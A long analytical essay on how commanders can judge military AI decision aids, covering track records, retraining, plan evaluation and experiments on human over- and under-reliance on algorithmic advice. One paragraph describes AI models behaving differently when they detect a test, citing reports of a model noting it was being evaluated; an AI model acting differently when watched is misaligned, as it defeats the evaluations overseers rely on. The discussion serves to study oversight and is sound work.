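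That calculation also assumes the command knows what share of its errors it fails to detect, which it usually won't. Troops can inspect wreckage more easily on ground they hold, and a drone can film an open field better than an alley, so the confirmed cases tend to be the easy ones. Three hundred strikes chosen at random and properly investigated would be better evidence than many thousands counted as successes because nobody complained. Investigating a random sample of the vehicles the model cleared would also be useful, because otherwise nobody may discover the targets it missed.

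Software updates cause a different difficulty, because a track record applies only to the version that produced it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, which can leave too little time to review one version fully before the next replaces it. A unit that confirms ten outcomes a week would need thirty weeks to collect 300. If the model changes every nine weeks, the unit gets 90 outcomes for each version, and even 90 correct calls rule out only error rates above about 3.3 per cent. Engineers can test each new version on stored cases in an afternoon, which will catch an update that has broken something, but those cases show only how the enemy behaved in the past.

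A test also misleads if the system behaves differently while being tested. Even software without advanced AI can do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions only then. A language model may do it without anyone programming it to, because test questions tend to be tidier than real ones and the model may respond to that difference. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it seemed to be in a test. If a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about how it behaves in tests. Mixing unannounced test cases into ordinary work would help, provided they look like real cases.

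A model's good record can also make the people around it less careful. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) cites a warning from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose one model errs 3 per cent of the time and an alert staff catches four errors in five, so 0.6 per cent of its recommendations are errors that nobody catches. A better model errs only 1 per cent of the time, but the staff has relaxed and catches one error in five, so the share of uncaught errors rises to 0.8 per cent. The command therefore needs a record of how well the staff and the model perform together, as well as one for the model alone.

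A good track record can still justify relying on a model in some cases. A model that identifies a common vehicle type in open country could build up a convincing record if the force using it later holds the ground and can check the identifications. This justification gets weaker as the cases become rarer and harder to confirm.

### Plans have no answer key

Pfaff accepts reliability as a reasonable standard for classifiers, since engineers can retrain a model when someone finds a mistake. He doesn't think it works for plans or for judgments of what the enemy intends. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which don't. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a meaningless pattern in the data.

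Suppose a commander thinks an AI planner is equally likely to be good, with plans that succeed 60 per cent of the time, or poor, with plans that succeed 40 per cent. If the first plan fails, the chance that the planner is good falls only from 50 to 40 per cent. Learning whether the AI plans better than the staff would take even longer. If the AI's plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and the staff's 50 per cent, an ordinary statistical test would need nearly 400 battles with each kind of plan to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

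Pfaff proposes judging the whole headquarters, people and machines together, by its "fit" instead of by reliability. He asks whether the system presents the relevant facts clearly without overloading its users. He also asks whether the staff and the machine arrive at plausible explanations that suit the situation and help someone decide what to do, and whether they revise those explanations when events contradict them. The staff would ask these questions in every decision cycle and watch for signs that its understanding of the battlefield was becoming less accurate. Pfaff doesn't expect perfection, just as a predator doesn't have to catch all its prey, only enough to survive.

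This describes a good headquarters well, but it gives a commander no clear standard for judging one. Two officers could disagree about whether the same staff fits its environment and have no way to settle it. Plausible explanations are also a poor test of a language model, which can produce them for bad plans as well as good ones. Judging fit takes many cycles, and an amphibious landing happens only once. The predator comparison also omits the harm to others, because a lion that misses a gazelle only goes hungry itself, while a mistaken attack may kill other people.

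A staff can still check some of a plan's assumptions against what happens. A plan to seize a bridge, for example, may assume that the enemy's reserve will need six hours to reach it, or that a side road will carry tanks after rain. The staff can write down such forecasts with their probabilities and score them afterwards, as it would a classifier's predictions. Good forecasts don't guarantee a good plan, but a planner whose assumptions keep turning out false is unlikely to be worth following.

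War games are another partial substitute for inspection. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among players, the players agreed far too readily. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

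The models were from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, which are now well out of date, so newer models may not have these habits. Kenneth Payne of King's College London later had newer models, including GPT-5.2, play simulated nuclear crises against each other, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Because the models played each other, his games can't show whether experts would have done the same. Neither design can show whether a model chose well, and newer models won't change that. Both measure how models behave, and the first also measures how closely they resemble experts, but nobody knows whether the experts chose well, so a model that found a better strategy than any of theirs would only be recorded as disagreeing with them.

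### Brilliant, or just wrong?

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) think AI will recommend strategies that look wrong to experts but work. Their example from history is Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, when he cut loose from his supply lines and marched between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Sherman, also a fine general, expected disaster, but the plan worked. Their example from AI is AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake but which turned out to be pivotal. Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it. The commander must then either act on advice that looks wrong or risk losing to an enemy who does.

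A program can learn and be tested more easily in Go than in war, because Go has fixed rules and every game ends with a clear winner. It can play enormous numbers of complete games and learn which unusual moves help it win. AlphaGo had a record that people could check, even when they couldn't explain a move. A model that plans land campaigns has at best a record in a simulator, and a plan that exploits a flaw in the simulator would look just as surprising as a brilliant one.

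Hill and Blair propose getting recommendations from several AI systems developed independently of each other. They take the idea from artillery, where crews fire only when separate aiming calculations agree within a set tolerance. If the systems agree, the recommendation goes to the commander. If they disagree, people look into the reasons, much as gunners correct their aim after seeing where the first shell fell.

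Suppose 100 recommendations look like mistakes to experienced officers, but 5 are brilliant and the other 95 are mistakes. A second system, used as a check, passes 80 per cent of the brilliant ones and 20 per cent of the mistakes. That leaves 4 brilliant plans and 19 bad ones, so a plan that passes has only a 17 per cent chance of being brilliant. If it also passes a third system of the same quality, the chance rises to 46 per cent, but only if the two systems' errors are independent. Systems trained on the same histories and war games may well share errors.

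The artillery comparison has another weakness. Two correct calculations of where to aim must nearly match because of the physics, but two good plans for taking a town can have almost nothing in common, so disagreement between planners may not mean that either is wrong. Requiring agreement also favours conventional plans, because several systems are more likely to arrive at those. If Grant had needed Sherman to reach the same plan independently, the army would never have marched on Vicksburg as it did. Sherman went along because he knew and trusted Grant. Hill and Blair themselves conclude that trust has to come from experience, but a new kind of plan has no track record.

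### Treating the system like a working dog

If records are thin, perhaps a person who knows the system well can make up for some of the missing information. Wood suggests that soldiers should treat an opaque system as a handler treats a combat assault dog. A handler doesn't know what goes on in the dog's head, but has learned from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash.

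A combat dog's handler works with it throughout its training, and Wood wants the same for AI. During training, handlers would learn what data the system is trained on, see the mistakes it makes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions suited the system, and could halt a strike even after an officer had ordered it. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Wood hopes this experience would give handlers reliable gut feelings about the system, which they could use when there is no time to check the data.

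Parts of the proposal seem clearly useful whether or not the comparison with dogs holds. An officer who has spent a week trying to fool a classifier will know more about its weak points than one who has only read the supplier's brochure. The proposal would also make a named person responsible for each use of the system.

Wood lists several limits to the comparison. A failure in a networked system can spread to many weapons at once, unlike a dog's mistake. Enemies can also jam an AI system or poison its training data. Soldiers may also become so attached to robots that they take the risks the robots are meant to spare them. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

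The bigger doubt is whether handlers' gut feelings would be reliable. A nervous dog pulls at the leash or flattens its ears, but a classifier draws the same box whether it is right or wrong. People develop sound intuitions when they find out quickly and often whether they were right, so a handler whose strikes go unconfirmed may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Wood concedes in a note that familiarity with an animal may not make its behaviour easier to predict. He calls his account a sketch and reports no experiment on handlers' hunches.

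Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Testers could ask handlers to predict which cases the system will get wrong, before they see the answers, and compare their predictions with those of officers who have never used it. If the handlers did no better, their familiarity with the system could not replace a record of its performance.

Updates also weaken this proposal more than most, because after retraining the handler may in effect be working with a different dog. The proposal is also hard to apply at scale, since Maven's 100,000 users can't all have been present while its models were in training. A commander will usually be relying on someone else's feel for the system, and will have to judge that person's record instead.

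### Keeping judgment in reserve

Wood and Rebera treat a commander's judgment as a resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions deplete and rest restores. Their default is not to use an opaque system. A commander should consider one only when she expects that, without it, she would run out of judgment before making all the decisions that matter. Even then, she should first look for a system whose workings are known, or for a subordinate with time to spare.

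They describe a commander who watches an enemy mobilise. She can handle the current threat, but sees that a second front or sabotage in her rear would overwhelm her. She can decide in advance what she would delegate to an opaque system. It might sort incoming intelligence, launch interceptors when certain triggers are met, or even run the whole targeting process, though only against incoming missiles and drones. Each option would save a different amount of her attention, but choosing between them also takes attention.

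Unlike the track-record argument, this one gives a commander a way to decide which tasks to hand over first. It also protects skills, because people keep making the decisions they have the capacity to make. Wood and Rebera picture that capacity as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Someone who delegates work to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0, and a higher reading means they delegated too much.

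But nobody has such a meter, and tired people are often bad at noticing how tired they are. Wood and Rebera accept that no general rule can make this assessment for a commander, and rely on her to have the honesty and courage to admit her limits. If she lacks those qualities, her superior should take the decision away from her. That is sensible, but the superior may be just as tired. Finishing each day near 0 also seems a poor target in war, because it leaves nothing for an attack at midnight.

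The default against opaque systems can also do harm. Suppose a rested commander wrongly approves 5 targets in 100, and a well-tested system would wrongly approve 2. If she keeps the task because she still has judgment to spare, the result is three more wrong strikes for every 100 she approves. Wood and Rebera allow for systems that clearly improve results, but under their rule about running out of judgment, she would still wait until she had none to spare. Someone who accepts the argument from track record would say she should hand the task over while she is fresh and give her attention to something she does better than the machine.

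Relying on the system is more dangerous when it would make more errors than an exhausted commander. Her exhaustion is a good reason to hand off work, but it isn't evidence that the system will do the work well. If she would wrongly approve 10 targets in 100 by the end of the day and an untested system would wrongly approve 20, she should keep the decision or hold fire. To know which of them would make fewer errors, she needs to get the system's error rate and her own when tired before the day she has to decide.

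## Do people follow algorithmic advice too much or too little?

A headquarters can't predict how well a commander and an AI system will perform together from their separate error rates, because people don't follow advice in proportion to its accuracy. In experiments, civilians have abandoned good algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and have also copied wrong answers from a chatbot while feeling more confident. Often the main problem is that people follow advice in the wrong cases, rather than that they follow it too much or too little overall.

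### Measuring reliance

For numerical estimates, researchers use a measure called weight of advice. Suppose an officer guesses that a convoy has 40 vehicles, the software estimates 60, and the officer settles on 50. The weight is how far the officer moved, divided by how far the advice was from the first guess:

(50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5.

A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that the officer adopted it completely.

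The best weight depends on how accurate each of them is. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, it is

H² / (H² + A²),

where H is the typical size of the officer's error and A the typical size of the software's. With an equally good adviser this gives 0.5. If the officer is typically out by 20 vehicles and the software by 10, it gives 0.8, and the officer should have settled on 56.

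Labels such as "hostile" and "civilian" can't be averaged, so researchers count how often people switch their answer after seeing advice. They ask for a person's own answer, show the advice and ask again. Only disagreements are informative, because if the person and the software both say "hostile", researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the software. They measure how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice is right, and how often people keep their answer when they were right and the advice is wrong.

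Suppose the software identifies 80 of 100 vehicles correctly, the officer identifies 70, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56 vehicles, only the software on 24, only the officer on 14, and neither on 6. If the officer switches in 18 of the 24 cases (75 per cent) and stands firm in 7 of the 14 (50 per cent), the officer ends up right on 81 vehicles. Someone who always follows the software scores 100 per cent on switching and zero on standing firm.

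This procedure makes people answer before they see the advice, whereas an officer watching a screen usually sees the box straight away. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them asked for an answer first. People may be more attached to an answer they have already given, so such experiments could understate how readily an officer accepts a label already on the screen.

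### Wrong rate or wrong cases?

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways people can lose out when using AI advice. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. They then calculate the best result a perfectly rational person could get by choosing, case by case, between the AI's answer and the human's.

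Next, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational person who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the cases. They call the gap between this person's result and the best possible result reliance loss, because it comes from following the AI at the wrong rate. Any further loss by the real person comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, and they call this discrimination loss.

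In the example, the officer and the software disagree about 38 vehicles. If the officer could always tell which of them was right, the result would be 94 (56 + 24 + 14), the best possible. The table breaks down the losses relative to that figure, in rounded numbers.

| What the officer does in the 38 disagreements | Right in 100 | Lost through the wrong rate | Lost through the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
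| Always follows the software | 80 | 14 | 0 |
| Follows it 80% of the time, at random | 78 | 6 | 10 |
| Follows it in 24 cases, at random | 76 | 0 | 18 |
| Follows it in 18 of the 24 cases where it is right and 7 of the 14 where it is wrong | 81 | 1 | 12 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The officer who picks 24 cases at random follows the software at exactly the ideal rate but gets the worst result. This officer accepts about nine wrong recommendations and rejects about nine right ones, so one investigator could report too much reliance and another too little. Guo and colleagues think similar confusion appears throughout the research. When a team does worse than the AI alone, people seem to rely on the AI too little, but when researchers examine the errors, they find that most come from people accepting wrong advice.

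Following the software in 80 per cent of disagreements can be too much or too little, depending on whether the officer can tell who is right. An officer who can tell should follow it in only 63 per cent of them (24 of 38). One who can't should always follow it, because it is right more often, and loses two correct answers in 100 by following it only 80 per cent of the time. Overruling a system about as often as it errs helps only if the officer has some idea which recommendations are wrong.

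The figure of 94 also depends on the officer and the software making independent errors. If the officer is wrong about every vehicle that the software gets wrong, no way of choosing between them can exceed 80. The table also counts all errors equally, but the framework can use any payoffs, so a command could count a wrong strike as 19 times as bad as a missed launcher.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

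Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school entrance test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either alone but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. People followed the AI slightly too often, but nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

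Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes that a rational person could have known the right choice in each case. This very high standard makes the loss from following advice in the wrong cases look large. They report that their conclusions held under a more conservative estimate.

In another of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that always following it would have worked almost as well as choosing perfectly between its answers and theirs. The participants did worse than if they had always followed it. An experiment like this can show that people overrule a better adviser, but it leaves almost no room for a person and an AI together to outperform the AI alone.

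In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. They did better when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no, and their yes-or-no answers didn't follow consistently from their probabilities. A command might therefore do better to ask an officer how likely a vehicle is to be hostile and apply the action threshold separately.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Pairs tended to gain when the person was more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate.

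That pattern fits the table. Random overrides do more harm than good on average when the software is more accurate than the person, and a person who is more accurate than the software may also be better at recognising bad advice. This casts doubt on the idea that a human check always makes a system safer, because a command is most likely to buy software that outperforms its staff. The command may still have reason to keep the person, who may prevent the errors that matter most even if the total number of errors rises.

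### Losing faith after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) presents the best-known evidence that people follow algorithms too little. It reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In three, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real business students had done. In the other two, they predicted the rankings of US states.

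Some participants first saw how a statistical model's forecasts turned out, some saw how human forecasts turned out, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether the model or a human would make all their paid forecasts. In most of the studies, the human was the participant. In the admissions study, which Dietvorst and colleagues describe most fully, people saw 15 results and then earned a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

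The model was more accurate than the humans in every study, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it beat the human. Someone who expected no errors could reasonably lose some confidence after seeing them, but choosing a forecaster who has just done worse is harder to defend. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

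The aversion developed when people watched the model make mistakes. Among participants who had not seen the model's results, more chose the model than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Readers often miss this and conclude that people dislike algorithms in general.

The choice was also all or nothing, whereas an officer can usually accept one recommendation and reject the next, which may make it easier to keep using an imperfect system. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Small adjustments can make a good forecast worse, but probably do less damage than dropping the algorithm altogether.

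### Preferring the algorithm

Logg and colleagues instead asked whether people rely more on the same advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the advice from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates.

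The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice came from the algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and moved by the average amount would have ended at 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with the people's. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. Researchers in the field had predicted the opposite.

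Even the people who preferred the algorithm followed it too little. The advice was an average of 415 guesses, which is normally much more accurate than one person's guess, so the best weight to give it was probably well above 0.5. People usually give even human advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35, so much of what looks like distrust of machines may be overconfidence in one's own judgment. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own.

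So the two sets of results are consistent. People who have not seen an algorithm fail tend to prefer its advice to another person's, but they are more reluctant to put it above their own judgment, and even more reluctant after seeing it make a mistake. An exception is a 1999 study, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which people kept agreeing with an "expert system" on logic problems even after seeing it make mistakes.

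### Rejecting a biased system and absorbing its bias

People may also lose faith in a system because it always errs in the same direction. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in Britain to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two AI systems. They had trained one system on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, so the second diagnosed dengue too often. From each system, they selected advice that was right exactly half the time.

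When participants' first answer was wrong and the system was right, they switched 55 per cent of the time with the balanced system but only 12 per cent with the biased one. They resisted the biased system's mistakes more often than the balanced system's (75 per cent against 58). Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the bias and then discounted the correct advice along with the wrong.

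Some of that discounting may have been sensible. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, but the researchers drew the fictitious patients from a dataset in which a third had dengue. A participant who believed the instructions had good reason to doubt a dengue diagnosis, and the measure would count that doubt as a mistake whenever the patient did have dengue.

The biased system's advice still made people more likely to choose dengue over a cold, while the balanced system's advice made them less likely to. Over the 60 cases with the biased system, people also chose dengue more and more often in their first answers, before seeing its advice.

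This could matter for the detector on the road with few hostile vehicles. If a supplier trains it on data in which half the vehicles are hostile, it may flag civilian ones too often. Officers could learn to dismiss its flags, including correct ones, and also start to see more vehicles as hostile when they judge for themselves. The standard switching measures would not capture this second effect, because they rely on the officer's first answer being independent of the software. The study was small and used laypeople, so it is only weak evidence of how strong either effect would be in officers.

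### When people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An officer may fire at a bus because the software labels it a launcher, or may overlook a launcher because the software hasn't marked it. In a 2012 review, mostly of medical software, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26 per cent more likely than no advice did.

An older experiment supports the warning by Zerilli and colleagues that people stop paying attention to reliable machines. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse at noticing when it missed a fault. When people had only the gauges to watch,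 they caught the failures efficiently with either system.

The danger in that experiment arose when the system performed steadily and people had other work to do. People have limited attention, so it makes sense to direct it where something seems likely to go wrong. Giving an officer fewer tasks might therefore help more than reminding them to stay alert.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three more recent experiments, in which 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Most participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and, on others, to give the tempting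 wrong answer with a short justification.

When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73 per cent of the time. They overruled it and found the right answer 20 per cent of the time, and overruled it but were still wrong the other 7 per cent.

The assistant misled people on far fewer puzzles than the 73 per cent suggests, because participants consulted it only about half the time and many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. In the first experiment, people got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong without the assistant and 69 per cent wrong when they could consult one that gave wrong answers. That is still a serious effect, and the relative increase is close to the 26 per cent in the medical review.

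It's also unclear that people followed the assistant too often. It was right about half the time, while people alone got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Someone who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would have done no worse, on average, by always copying it than by working alone. But participants were bad at telling them apart. In the first experiment they followed 93 per cent of the right answers they received and 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

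The assistant also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People who had it rated their confidence at 77 per cent, compared with 65 for those without it, but their accuracy averaged about 51 per cent, compared with 46. The 2026 paper *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. An officer who says "I don't know" sends the drone round for a second pass, so AI advice could lead to fewer checks even if the officer follows no more recommendations than before.

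### What pushes people each way

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure did not make people follow a machine more. Participants given 30 seconds for each puzzle adopted 72 per cent of the wrong answers they received, against 75 per cent for those with no limit. They also took less of the good advice, 67 per cent against 80, though the difference between these two drops could be chance.

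Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, applies the study to targeting and writes that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI rather than overriding it. The study reports an odds ratio of 3.2, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10. But that ratio compares adopting the assistant's wrong answer with overruling the assistant and then solving the puzzle. People under the time limit overruled it nearly as often as others did, but were much less likely to then find the right answer. If officers with 72 seconds for each recommendation behave the same way, counting how often they overrule the software won't show whether they are catching its errors.

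Feedback can worsen or improve how people use algorithmic advice. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing results made people less willing to use a good model. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for people without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right ones.

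One likely reason for the difference is that people can check a puzzle's answer with some arithmetic, so feedback gives them a reason to make the effort. Nobody could check a forecast of a student's career that way, and the participants had to accept or reject the model as a whole. The position of an officer looking at a blurred vehicle is closer to theirs, and the officer may wait weeks to learn what it was, or never learn. Shaw and Nave also combined payment with feedback, so their result doesn't show the effect of feedback alone.

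Experts tend to rely less on algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave it less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Experts may have good reasons to trust their own judgment in general and still be wrong to do so when the algorithm is better.

Reasoning ability seems to help in a different way. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting wrong answers, as were those who enjoy effortful thinking. People who trusted AI more were worse at it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports that people who enjoy effortful thinking less were more likely to be persuaded by a wrong assistant. These are correlations, so they don't show that training officers to think harder would make them better at rejecting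 wrong advice.

People's willingness to follow an algorithm also depends on the task. They have preferred friends to software for recommending books and jokes, and doctors to computers for advice about an operation. They are more willing to use an algorithm when a question has a definite answer that is hard to work out. Input's *researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans* reports an experiment on counting people in photographs, in which participants favoured the algorithm more as the crowds grew. An officer might therefore readily accept a machine's count of vehicles but resist its plan of attack, even if its record is the same for both.

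High stakes are the hardest condition to study. In these experiments a mistake usually cost someone a dollar or less, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. An officer who may kill the wrong person has a much stronger reason to check the recommendation, but may also want a decision that matches it as protection against blame. Experiments with such small payments can't show which motive would be stronger.

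## What have experiments on military decisions found?

Civilians in a simulated drone mission changed their answer more than half the time when a robot gave a different one, although the robot's answers were random. American officer cadets seldom switched to an AI's wrong answer, and Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from human officers. The researchers set different tasks and used different measures of relying on a machine too much or too little, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

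### Civilians and a robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two runs of the same simulated mission, one with 135 people in a university laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. At each of 12 sites, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs, one at a time, for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

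People labeled each image "enemy" or "civilian" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its opinion, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had said it could process such images but might be wrong. It actually processed nothing, and it agreed with the person half the time, whether or not the person was right. Participants did not learn during the mission whether their answers were right.

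| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identifications that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer. Because it agreed half the time, accuracy over the whole mission fell by about half as much as the table shows, or roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

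People clearly relied on the robot too much, given its accuracy. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time and the robot disagrees at random, the robot will be right in only about 28 per cent of the disagreements, so people would have done best to ignore it.

Participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from its frequent disagreement that it was faulty, but people who doubt their own answers should expect a good adviser to disagree often too. Someone who thinks they are right 55 per cent of the time should expect a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time to disagree with them in 46 per cent of cases (0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9). That is five or six times in 12, and the guessing robot disagreed six times.

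Participants also seem to have assumed that the robot was good at the task. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85, although they had seen no evidence of either. An officer who gets new software without a record of its errors is in a similar position.

The robot's agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points on the 100-point scale. The robot agreed at random, so its agreement gave them no reason to be more confident.

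People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues think this may mean that bad advice to do harm is less persuasive than bad advice to refrain from it. If so, the overall rate of reversals somewhat overstates how readily people would fire on a machine's advice. The instructions had warned participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so holding fire didn't look like the safe option.

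The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9 per cent of identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Military software with no face or voice could therefore have a similar effect.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't resemble the way armed forces identify targets. The most important difference may be that the decisive evidence disappeared before participants had to answer. They couldn't look for the symbol again, so they had only an uncertain memory to compare with the robot's opinion.

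### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task in which people could check the advice themselves in at least some rounds. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, with urban samples from China and Russia. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

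Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In the five easier rounds, they could still find the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. In some of the harder rounds, a feature was completely hidden.

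After giving a first answer, people usually received advice and could change their mind. The advice was presented as coming from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was no more reliable than a coin toss, however its source was described.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance varied with people's background in AI, which they measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

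If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make officers who distrust a system trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who know more about it may differ in other ways. Also, only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the knowledge questions correctly, so the questions were a poor way to separate moderate knowledge from expertise.

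### What the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, which came to 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians.

| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
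| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the counted trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about twice as high, at 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These figures are adjusted for sex, age, practice results, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI.

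The rates of rejecting right advice are probably not strong evidence of algorithm aversion in either group, because Kahn and colleagues treat advice as followed only if a person switched to it. Someone whose first answer was already right had nothing to switch and should not count as having rejected the advice.

They report avoiding this by keeping only the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests that they kept the others too. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it (236 × 5 × 4/9). Random advice contradicts an answer to a two-option question about half the time, so keeping only the contradictions should have left about 260 trials. The reported count is 516.

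Many of the 229 recorded rejections may therefore come from cadets who agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system. But if the count includes cadets who already agreed with the AI, it can't support the paper's conclusion that rejecting right advice was much more common than accepting wrong advice.

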